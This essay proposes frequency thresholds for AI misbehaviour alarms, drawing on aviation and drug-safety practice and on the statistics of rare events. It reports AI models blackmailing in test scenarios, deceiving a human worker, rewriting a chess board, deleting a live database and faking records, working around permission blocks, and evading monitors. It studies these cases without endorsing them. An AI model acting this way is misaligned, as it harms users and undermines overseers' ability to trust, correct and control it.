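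Models that think they are being tested may misbehave less or more, and there is evidence for both. When Anthropic instructed Claude to decide whether a blackmail scenario was a test before acting, it misbehaved less in runs where it said the scenario was a test than in runs where it said the situation was real. This is a correlation, since whatever made a run seem real might also have made blackmail more attractive. Interventions provide stronger evidence. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that removing a model's reasoning about being tested can increase its covert actions in scheming tests. In the opposite direction, *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* cites a 2025 result that models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. It also notes that a model without a search tool or today's date can mistake a real request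 for fiction, in which case the extra misbehavior would occur in production.

Whether a tester can fix a difference between test and deployment behavior depends on its cause. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates incidental dependence, where a model handles unfamiliar test formats badly, from strategic dependence, where it pursues different aims when it detects a test. More varied formats should help with the first, but with the second, more tests of the same kind may only produce more good behavior. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) similarly distinguishes suspicion of being tested that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the environment. If the task arouses suspicion and real users set the same tasks equally often, the suspicion arises in deployment too, and the test rate remains a reasonable guide. It is not a reasonable guide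 if the suspicion comes from something found only in the test, such as a crudely faked file system. To tell the two sources apart, AISI took tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them in its test environment.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Critics say that rates from scenarios like the blackmail test reveal little about real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction and found that trainers had been prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that an elaborate story written to lead models toward blackmail "tells us relatively little about their propensity to do so", or about how common blackmail would be in the world. Many such studies also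 lack a control that would separate scheming from following instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite the weak match between experiments and real settings as a reason to collect incidents from ordinary use instead.

The researchers who build the scenarios mostly accept the point about prevalence but reject the conclusion. Aengus Lynch, lead author of the blackmail study, told Transformer for *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had deliberately closed off the model's other options, but that the model could still have accepted being replaced. On this view, the scenario is a stress test that shows safety training failed somewhere, which a developer would want to know before the model reaches more powerful positions.

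Their case against relying on traffic alone is strong. Williams and colleagues, whose method depends on traffic, concede that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million (the chance is about 10%). Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with tools that users didn't have at the time. And real use is stranger than the critics suppose. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* describes the popular practice of running a coding agent in an unattended loop, often overnight, that repeats the same prompt until the task is done. It also cites a case at Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a setting whose name included a warning that anyone using it for another purpose would be fired.

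The critics can answer that odd deployments are still deployments, so somebody should count them. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right question is "how likely is it, and under what conditions this becomes more likely". Finding one prompt that produces the misbehavior doesn't answer that question.

Much of the disagreement comes down to one unmeasured number, the share $w$ of real episodes that resemble the scenario. The overall rate is

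$$r = (1 - w)\,r_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,r_{\text{scenario}}$$

Suppose people run a million agent episodes a day and a model blackmails in 96% of episodes like Anthropic's. If one episode in a million is like that, the model will blackmail someone about once a day; if one in a billion is, about once every three years. The 96% rate is the same in both cases, and a sample of 10,000 ordinary conversations would almost certainly contain no blackmail in either. Even a good estimate of $w$, the share of such episodes, would not show whether the model behaves the same way in a real company as in an invented one.

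### Wordings that satisfy both sides

A criterion can avoid the dispute by setting a separate threshold for each class of input, so that the rate on one class is not treated as the rate on the other. The limits below only illustrate the form of such a criterion.

| Input class | What the criterion must fix in advance | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Products, users, dates, random sampling | More than 5 per million episodes |
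| Written scenarios | The list of scenarios, with some kept secret | More than 2% of runs in any one scenario |
| Optimized inputs | The search method and its budget | Any input found with an elicitation probability above 50% |

Critics are guaranteed that a scenario result will not be treated as an estimate of everyday behavior, and defenders that a clean record in traffic will not be used to dismiss a bad scenario result. Some scenarios have to stay secret because a developer can train a model on the published ones. The model may then do well on the blackmail test without behaving any better in a similar situation with different details.

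Another wording uses real traffic but counts only the episodes that put the model under pressure: "Among episodes in which the agent lacks a permission it needs, alarm if it works around the restriction in more than 0.5%." Suppose that agents meet such a block in 2% of episodes and work around it in 1% of those. The rate over all episodes is 0.02%, below a general limit of 0.1%, but the conditional rate is twice its limit and triggers the alarm. This comes close to what Orallo asks for, and the data come from situations that users created. It works only for pressures common enough to show up in logs, so it couldn't be used for a threat of replacement that arises once in a billion episodes.

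The criterion also has to specify in advance how to treat results when the model recognizes a scenario as a test, because the developer will be tempted to dismiss a bad result on those grounds. A low rate shouldn't count as a pass if the model often remarked that it was being tested, and the testers should have to try again with a more realistic scenario. A high rate should trigger the alarm whatever the model believed, because misbehavior during a test can affect real targets. In July 2026, for example, agents taking part in a test broke into Hugging Face.

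## Choosing the number: rates, totals and severity

OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts in any given week. That is roughly 500,000 people. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a study of rules for reporting AI incidents, gives both figures. They don't show that the chatbot caused anyone's condition, but they do show that whether a limit is a rate or a total matters as much as its size. ChatGPT would stay under a limit of 0.1% of users but exceed a limit of 100,000 users.

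### Fixed rates and fixed totals

Suppose an alarm has a rate limit of 1 in 100,000 episodes and a total limit of 50 occurrences a day, and a model misbehaves in 4 of every million episodes. The model stays the same while people use it more.

| Episodes a day | Occurrences a day | Occurrences the rate limit permits | Rate limit crossed | Total limit crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 10 | no | no |
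| 10 million | 40 | 100 | no | no |
| 100 million | 400 | 1,000 | no | yes |

When use grows tenfold, the rate limit permits ten times as many occurrences. The total limit stays at 50, so the model crosses it when use reaches 12.5 million episodes a day, even though the model has not changed.

A rate describes the model, so people can use it to compare two models or two versions of one. It also catches a bad model early. A new product that misbehaves in 1% of its 3,000 daily episodes would produce only 30 occurrences a day, too few to reach the total limit. But the total matters even when the rate is low, because successful episodes don't help the people harmed, and the number of staff who clean up after incidents doesn't automatically rise with usage. A developer can also lower the rate without reducing harm by counting trivial episodes, such as one-word autocompletions. Adding nine of these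 for each real episode cuts the rate to a tenth. A developer can get around a limit on totals by splitting one model into several named versions, each with its own allowance.

A criterion can use both limits and trigger when a model crosses either. With a rate limit $R$, a total limit $T$ and a volume of use $V$, the highest rate the model may have is

$$r_{\max} = \min\left(R, \frac{T}{V}\right)$$

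The two limits coincide at a volume of $T/R$, here 5 million episodes a day. Below that volume the rate limit is stricter, and above it the total limit is. The total limit allows misbehavior in 5 episodes per million at 10 million episodes a day, but in only 0.5 per million at 100 million. To stay within the limit at 100 million, the model in the table would have to misbehave one-eighth as often.

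European financial regulation already uses both a rate and a total. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, banks and insurers classify a computer failure as major based partly on whether it affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients. The absolute number is the stricter threshold for firms with more than a million clients, and the percentage is stricter for smaller ones.

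Crossing the two limits should lead to different responses. If the rate has gone up, something about the model or its inputs has changed, and the developer should find out what. If only the total has gone up, there may be nothing new to find, and the developer has to choose between improving the model, adding monitoring and restricting use.

### Whether one case is enough

Some people would set the total limit for the gravest acts at one. Their best argument is that one copy's behavior is evidence about every copy. If one copy of a model tries to smuggle its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, any other copy given the same input is equally likely to do the same, whereas an employer who catches an employee stealing learns mainly about that employee. A single attempt also rules out the possibility that the model never does this. If testers saw it once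 in 10,000 episodes and users run a million similar episodes a day, the best single guess, though a very rough one, is 100 attempts a day. For an act that can't be undone, waiting for more cases to estimate the rate better is a poor use of time.

Gomez and colleagues build this into their proposed framework for deciding which incidents need an international response. Three kinds of event trigger escalation immediately, even if harm can't be confirmed: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control over a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The researchers justify not waiting for harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can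 see both the cause and the harm. For instance, a developer may see its model explain how to make a nerve agent, but it can't see what the user does next.

The smallpox rule has an advantage over most AI criteria. Smallpox no longer circulates, so its background rate is zero, and a laboratory can tell it from chickenpox. Misbehavior by a language model often looks just like an ordinary mistake, and a large enough sample will contain mistakes of every kind.

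Summerfield and colleagues make this objection using the ape-language studies. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The researchers had many signs on record to choose from and didn't estimate how often such a combination would occur by chance. With 132 signs there are 17,424 ordered pairs, so a chimpanzee that produced 100,000 pairs at random, using every sign equally often, would make each pair about six times, including "water bird". A swan might not be in view at those moments, but the chimpanzee would also produce thousands of other pairs that could impress someone. Researchers searching AI logs have far more material to choose from.

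On this view, models shouldn't be held to a baseline of perfect behavior, because a system that samples its outputs will sometimes do something that looks sinister without any tendency behind it. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of calls can show which. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of a habit. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8%, and the study's definition of a hack included moves that were merely unexpected, some of which may just have been bad chess.

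A famous single case can be weaker evidence than its retellings suggest. In testing before the release of GPT-4, the model told a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, to get him to solve a CAPTCHA. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, present this as a system working out for itself that deception was the best strategy. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing, and that the prompts and transcript aren't public. So a single-case trigger needs a standard of proof, such as a complete transcript that somebody outside the developer has read.

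How much one case proves depends mainly on how many innocent look-alikes the sample should contain. If ordinary errors produce something reviewers would mistake for the act at a rate of $q$ per episode, reviewers who search $N$ episodes should expect $qN$ look-alikes. Suppose an agent deletes a log of its own errors, with no intent to hide them, once in 100,000 episodes. A search of a million episodes should then turn up about ten apparent cover-ups, so one more proves very little. If ordinary errors produce something resembling an escape of the model's weights only once in a billion episodes, the expected number of look-alikes in the same search is 0.001, and a single case is strong evidence of a real attempt.

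A single-case trigger is a fixed total of one, so like any fixed total it becomes more prone to false alarms as use grows. In the weights example, a billion episodes would produce one innocent look-alike on average. The rule therefore works best for a bounded set of episodes, such as pre-release tests, or for acts too elaborate to be explained as a slip.

Summerfield and colleagues also discuss the argument that, with so much at stake, people should accept any kind of evidence of scheming. They answer that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how people assess the evidence, because it invites groupthink, and weak claims damage the credibility of the whole field. That is a good rule for estimating a probability, but it doesn't settle when to act. If $p$ is the chance that the model would commit sabotage, $L$ the loss if it does and $C$ the cost of a pause, then pausing makes sense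 when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a pause costs \$10 million and would prevent a \$10 billion loss, pausing is justified once the probability of that loss exceeds 0.1%. Someone can therefore think the model is almost certainly harmless and still want the pause, without overstating the evidence. The damage from false alarms belongs in $C$, the cost of the pause, and raises this threshold.

### Lower limits for graver acts

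The same reasoning applies to rates. The expected harm in a year is the rate times the volume times the harm per occurrence, so if people are willing to bear a yearly harm $H$, the limit on the rate is

$$r = \frac{H}{V L}$$

Here $L$ is the harm from one occurrence. With a billion episodes a year and a tolerated loss of \$1 million for each kind of act (all invented figures), the limits spread over seven orders of magnitude:

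| Act | Harm per occurrence | Occurrences tolerated a year | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have run a test it didn't run | \$10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deleting a customer's database | \$100,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| Sabotaging a power grid | \$100 million | 0.01 | 1 in 100 billion |

Testers can't check the last limit before release because that would take hundreds of billions of clean runs. For acts of that kind, the writer of the criteria has to rely instead on a trigger that a single case sets off and on requirements for the safeguards around the model.

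The proportional rule is only a starting point. It treats ten million false claims as equivalent to one attack on a power grid, and most people would rather have the false claims, because a society recovers more easily from scattered small losses. That is a reason to make the limits fall faster than the harm rises. The harm from mild acts still needs to be totaled. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that, at the peak, people were using the chatbot Grok to create about 6,700 sexualized images of others without their consent per hour. On a five-level severity scale, they suggest that each image might score 2 or 3 and the whole wave 4 or 5, so a rule applied to each image separately would never have triggered an alarm. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that the wave didn't reach level 4 in any single category of harm, so the scale doesn't handle accumulation well.

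### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft regulators have graded probability by severity for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, first attached numbers to system failures in 1982, as aircraft came to depend on more systems whose failure could bring them down. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for large airplanes, sets these limits:

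| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability in words | Per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

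The last figure comes from dividing an overall limit among possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the aim is less than one accident caused by the aircraft's systems per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

The terms in the table are also defined by totals. A failure is "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen in the whole operating life of all airplanes of that type. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 airplanes and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours, and a failure that happens once per billion hours should happen 0.06 times. That rate meets the definition by total only because the fleet flies far fewer than a billion hours, and only for one failure condition at a time. All 100 conditions together would cause about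 six accidents. An AI criterion that sets a separate limit for each of many misbehaviors also needs a limit on their sum.

Severity grading carries over to AI, but the one-in-a-billion figure doesn't. A popular chatbot could plausibly receive a billion requests a day, so one catastrophe per billion requests would mean one a day. The denominator is also harder to determine. Airlines know how long their planes fly, and the federation prefers hours to flights because time exposed to a risk relates best to people's lives. A developer can log the use of its own service, but outsiders usually can't see those logs, and once people download a model and run it themselves, nobody has a complete count. Hours are also a less consistent measure for AI agents, since an agent might take ten actions in an hour or ten thousand.

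The biggest difference is that engineers calculate such a low probability from the failure rates of separate channels, rather than test-flying an airplane for a billion hours. If two channels each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. This calculation depends on independence. The FAA treats any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure, and it doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable.

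For an AI system, the two channels might be an agent and a second model that monitors it. Suppose the agent does something dangerous in 1 of 10,000 episodes and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous acts. If the monitor's misses are independent of what the agent does, a dangerous act gets through in 1 of 10 million episodes. But if the monitor comes from the same family of models, the reasoning that misled the agent may also mislead the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the dangerous acts for that reason, one gets through in 1 of 20,000 episodes, 500 times as often.

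The FAA considers it infeasible at present to quantify the probability of errors by pilots and mechanics, and its category of external events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. A model that misjudges its instructions or evades a monitor has more in common with those cases than with a worn valve. The FAA also acknowledges that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, and it lets manufacturers rely on a controlled development process whose rigor increases with the severity of a possible failure. Its numbers supplement engineering judgment. An AI criterion could adopt the rule on single failures without using any numbers, by requiring that no single safeguard be the only thing preventing a misbehaving model from causing a catastrophe.

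### Frequency classes for side effects

Medicine has a scale of frequency words with fixed meanings. The European Medicines Agency prescribes it in a template for cancer drug product information, and *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, from Croatia's medicines regulator HALMED, traces the classes to an international working group, CIOMS III. The right-hand column applies the scale to an AI system with a million episodes a day.

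| Class | Share of patients | Equivalent at 1 million episodes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 100,000 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 100 |

A developer could adopt this scale now. It would separate the two behaviors that Anthropic's April card called "rare". Attempts to get past network restrictions would stay "rare", and the other behavior would become "very rare". But the scale's lowest class is too broad for AI, because it includes both a behavior that occurs once in 11,000 episodes and one that occurs once in a billion. At a billion episodes a day, the first would occur about 91,000 times a day and the second about once.

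The category also depends on the unit counted. GPT-5.4 lied about its use of tools in about 2 of every 1,000 turns of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which would make the behavior "uncommon". But medicine counts patients. If someone has 1,000 turns with the model in a year and the lies are independent, the chance of at least one is about 86% ($1 - 0.998^{1000}$), so the behavior would be "very common" if counted by user.

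Independence is less of a problem in medicine than in AI, because one patient's side effect seldom causes another's. Agents can read each other's messages, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. Researchers running a clinical trial also know how many patients took the drug and for how long. Causes are harder to establish, and the European Medicines Agency has companies state, where it applies, that some events counted in trials may come from the disease or another medicine. For side effects reported only after a drug's launch, the scale has an extra class, "frequency not known", for cases where nobody can estimate the frequency from the available data. That class would suit the "few dozen significant incidents" in Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, which were reported without a denominator.

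The classes standardize how people describe frequency, but they don't trigger any action. Someone still has to decide how frequent is too frequent, because a very common side effect may be acceptable in a cancer drug that prolongs life, while a very rare one may be enough to withdraw a headache pill.

### Limits already crossed and limits crossed too late

Suppose a committee decides that models shouldn't lie about their tools in more than 1 of 10,000 turns. GPT-5.4's rate was about 20 times as high, so this generous-sounding limit would have set off the alarm on the day the committee published it. The committee could then ignore the alarm, which teaches everyone to ignore the next one, or raise the limit, which looks like changing the rules to avoid the alarm even if the new limit is more sensible.

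Measuring the current model first avoids this. If the committee had known that the rate was 2 in 1,000, it could have set a limit of, say, 6 in 1,000 to catch a threefold increase. Or it could have openly declared the current rate intolerable, which is a claim about the present and doesn't need a tripwire. But a measured baseline can make whatever models do today seem normal. If each new release is allowed twice the rate of the one before, the rate can be 32 times as high after five releases without triggering an alarm. The criterion should name the model and date of the baseline and keep them fixed.

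Gomez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering what they call standing conditions, which are constant low-level harms such as chatbots worsening some users' mental state. A trigger based on the presence of such a harm would never switch off. They prefer a trigger based on an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, much as banks compare fraud losses with a baseline. This would require agreed categories of harm, continuous monitoring instead of one-off studies, and then tolerances. Until then, they warn, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

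A limit can also be so high that the harm comes first. Suppose that each occurrence of some misbehavior has a chance $h$ of causing a disaster, independently of the others. If the alarm goes off only after $T$ occurrences, the chance that the disaster has already happened by then is

$$P = 1 - (1 - h)^T$$

With $h$ at 1%, $P$ is 63% for a limit of 100 occurrences and 4.9% for a limit of five. Delays add to the count. At ten occurrences a day, 70 more happen during a week-long investigation.

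The limit has to avoid both of these failures. If a model misbehaves once in a million episodes and runs 30 million episodes a month, the baseline is 30 occurrences a month. If $h$ is 1 in 10,000 and people accept a 1% chance of disaster before the alarm, they can allow about 100 occurrences. Any monthly limit between 30 and 100 works in the first month, though the total needs a reset date and the 1% risk applies again in each period. If use then grows fourfold, the baseline rises to 120 a month and no limit avoids both failures. The developer must lower the rate, make each occurrence less dangerous, or admit that the alarm should already be sounding. In practice $h$ is the least certain of these figures, but a rough guess can still rule out limits that are far too high.

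Several current laws trigger only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, as Gomez and colleagues read it. The law also sets a bar of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than \$1 billion in damage. Nearly all of the EU AI Act's categories of serious incident also require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. These rules may suit a regulator investigating accidents, but they can't serve as early warning because they count the consequences of misbehavior rather than the misbehavior itself. Gomez and colleagues found one exception, a clause in SB 53 about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but the words they quote from it don't include a frequency.

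### What existing AI documents say about frequency

Gomez and colleagues propose a framework with single-case triggers and a step for grouping related incidents within a time window, but they give no numbers for the tolerances they recommend. They also report that no AI framework yet triggers on an abnormal change in the rate of a harm.

The Institute for Security and Technology, the American think tank where Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly work, has published a scale of warning levels for loss of control over AI. The scale borrows from intelligence agencies' methods for warning of attacks and resembles Britain's terrorism threat levels.

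| Level | What the description says about frequency |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing observed anywhere |
| 1 | Seen only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | "Isolated" production incidents, or several research findings that agree; "sporadic" |
| 3 | "Multiple" production incidents with consistent patterns |
| 4 | "Widespread" production incidents |
| 5 | Harm "at scale" |

None of these words comes with a number or a denominator. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reported 698 incidents in five months, which is "multiple" and which some people would call "widespread". If we assume a billion agent episodes, the rate is 0.7 per million, which others could fairly call "isolated".

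Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also describe a 2025 incident that could belong at level 2 or level 4, depending on how their scale is read. A coding assistant deleted a company's live database after explicit instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and claimed that nobody could restore the data. They link this kind of behavior to three of their seven indicators of danger: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The description of level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and this case has the last three. If any one item is enough, the world reached level 4 in 2025, but if all are necessary, the case is an isolated production incident and belongs at level 2. They take no position on the current level. After the release of Mythos Preview, two of them matched behaviors from Anthropic's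 card to the indicators in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026), again without assigning a level.

METR has the most developed severity scale for agent behavior. It applied the scale to 44 incidents collected for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each incident gets two scores, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and one for how hard it tried to hide that. Each score has four tiers, defined by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task's limits, through getting around routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are actively investigating or trying to shut the agent down. The agent both overreached and deceived in 25 of the incidents, and in five it took steps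 that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its traces from the logs.

Grading by the oversight needed is a good idea, because it works for misbehavior that happened to do no damage and doesn't require anyone to guess a loss in dollars. But the tiers don't include frequencies. A writer could add them, for example by having the alarm trigger on a single verified case of resisting shutdown, or on more than one case of getting around routine monitoring per million episodes.

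The laboratories' own safety frameworks concentrate on capability, meaning what a model can do when someone tries to make it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for example, states no frequency. Omitting a frequency is defensible up to a point for capabilities, since a malicious user can try again after a failure. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 1% of attempts, someone who makes 300 independent attempts and can recognize a success has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

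When nobody asks for the misbehavior, it arises through the volume of ordinary use rather than the efforts of a determined user, and a framework has to set a threshold for how much is too much. Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues welcome this as a move from theory to concrete protocols, but their account includes no rate of interference that would trigger those protocols.

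## How many samples are needed, and when the threshold counts as crossed

Once a criterion states a rate, someone must judge from a limited number of samples whether the model is above or below it. The simplest result to interpret is a test in which the behavior never appeared, but people often take even that to mean the behavior never happens.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ and the samples are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them come out clean is $(1-r)^n$. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean test, so a clean test is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate that would give a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper confidence bound, and it solves

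$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-r) = -2.996$. Since $\ln(1-r)$ is very close to $-r$ when $r$ is small,

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. It takes 2,995 clean samples to support "below 1 in 1,000" and about 3 million to support "below 1 in a million". If the behavior does turn up, the test has to be larger to support the same claim:

| Occurrences seen | Upper bound on the rate | Samples needed for "below 1 in 1,000" |
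|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | about 7,800 |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | about 17,000 |

The figure $3/n$ is also the detection limit of a test that looks for at least one occurrence, because a behavior at that rate has a 95% chance of appearing in $n$ samples. Anthropic had another model probe Mythos Preview in about 2,300 sessions, so the detection limit was about 1.3 in 1,000 sessions. Those sessions could easily have missed a less common behavior.

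Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without a death can claim only that the risk of death is below about 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarize medical trials, lists two questions to ask about any reported zero: how thorough the methods for detecting the harm were, and how many patients the researchers followed for how long. The first applies to AI tests too, because a test will also look clean if the grader misses the behavior.

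Applying the rule mechanically can make a side effect look more common than it is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to use it for side effects that only came to light after a drug's launch. If a company tested a drug on 300 patients and none had the side effect, the upper bound on its frequency is 1 in 100, which puts it in the "common" class.

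*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that using the upper bound as an estimate in order to be conservative may backfire in later decisions. Suppose an old model is known from long use to misbehave in 5 of 1,000 episodes, and its replacement has completed 300 test episodes without misbehavior. The replacement's upper bound is 10 in 1,000, so a developer who compares the old rate with the new bound will keep the old model. But someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would now expect the new model's rate to be about 3.3 in 1,000, and would see a 78% chance that it is lower than the old model's.

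The paper advises being "candid" rather than conservative and starting from a realistic prior, meaning a stated belief about the rate before the test. The choice of prior matters. Williams and colleagues turned their counts into forecasts with a different neutral-looking prior, the Jeffreys prior, which would put the new model's rate at about 1.7 in 1,000, half as high. The bound is still better for an alarm criterion, because a developer and its critics don't have to agree on a prior to use it, but it's the wrong number for weighing costs.

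### Rates that testing can't reach

The same arithmetic applies to certifying aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every 10 billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

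Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester may conclude if no failure comes at all. If the tester starts with no knowledge about the failure rate and the software runs cleanly for a time $t_0$, the chance that it stays clean for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Software that has run without failure has an even chance of lasting as long again. To establish a median of a billion hours to the first failure, a tester therefore needs a billion hours of running without failure, unless they had strong reasons to trust the software beforehand. By the same formula, a model that has completed a million episodes without the behavior has a 50% chance of getting through the next million without it and a 10% chance of getting through the next nine million, which a popular product could run in a morning.

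Language models can be tested more quickly than flight computers. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it takes about as long as flying it. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test would shrink to 1.32 years. Tests of AI agents also count episodes rather than hours, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so the limit is money. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents an episode, 3 million clean episodes would cost \$300,000, which a large company can afford, and the 3 billion needed for "below 1 in a billion" would cost \$300 million.

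In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the 1993 paper and made a similar concession. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but then other doubts mattered more, such as whether the test setup and the program that judged the outputs could be trusted. They also complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

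Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, as aviation does, doesn't avoid the need for a long test. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours if they were independent. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, someone who tested them for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of never seeing it happen, and might conclude that the programs were independent. The individual rates also need testing. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 of 10,000 episodes, and a monitor should miss only 1 in 1,000 of those acts. Confirming the monitor's rate takes about 3,000 genuine dangerous acts, all of them caught. Collecting them takes about 30 million episodes, as many as a direct test of the combined rate.

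Another shortcut is to rely on the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini quote a formula, $(n+1)/(n+2)$, for the chance that a new model stays below the limit after $n$ earlier models did, if it is as likely to do so as each of them was. After five such models, the chance is 6 in 7. The remaining 14% chance of failure is far too high to support a claim about one-in-a-million events, and assuming the models are alike is generous when each one is more capable than the last.

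The third is to find the misbehavior, train it out and carry on counting. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired system for a long time. The clean samples from before the fix came from a different model, so the count should restart from zero after retraining. This makes a 3-million-sample test expensive for a company that updates its model every month.

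Littlewood and Strigini rejected two opposite conclusions that people drew from the two 1993 papers. Some engineers had decided that asking for a failure probability wasted money and encouraged self-delusion. Others argued that regulators were right to certify software on good working practices alone, since nobody could demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini thought that when the evidence falls short, people should hold back the system, deploy it while admitting that confidence is limited, or openly accept a less strict requirement. They considered the last option a political decision about acceptable risk that shouldn't be disguised as a technical finding.

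An AI developer can take a middle course and release in stages. If a product will handle 100 million episodes a day, opening it to 3% of that traffic yields 3 million episodes a day, enough to support a claim of "below one in a million" if all of them are clean and the monitoring is good. Any failure would affect real people, so this approach suits acts that can be undone.

### Three occurrences in 2,000 samples

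Most disputes will be about tests in which the misbehavior occurred. Suppose a criterion calls for an alarm if the model misbehaves in more than 1 in 1,000 episodes, and testers see three occurrences in 2,000 episodes. The observed rate is 1.5 in 1,000, which is above the limit. But a model whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 would misbehave three or more times in 2,000 episodes about 32% of the time.

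An exact confidence interval gives the range of rates consistent with the count. Its lower end is the rate at which three or more occurrences would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would have the same chance. It's called exact because the calculation uses the count's binomial distribution instead of the bell-curve approximation, which fails when counts are small. Here the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 in 1,000.

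The developer can therefore truthfully say that the test hasn't shown the model to be over the limit, even though a critic would be right that the model may be at four times the limit. Both are reading the criterion correctly, because it doesn't specify which number has to exceed 1 in 1,000.

| Wording | Figure compared with 1 in 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if the observed rate is over the limit | 1.5 | alarm |
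| Alarm if the rate is shown to be over the limit | lower bound, 0.3 | no alarm |
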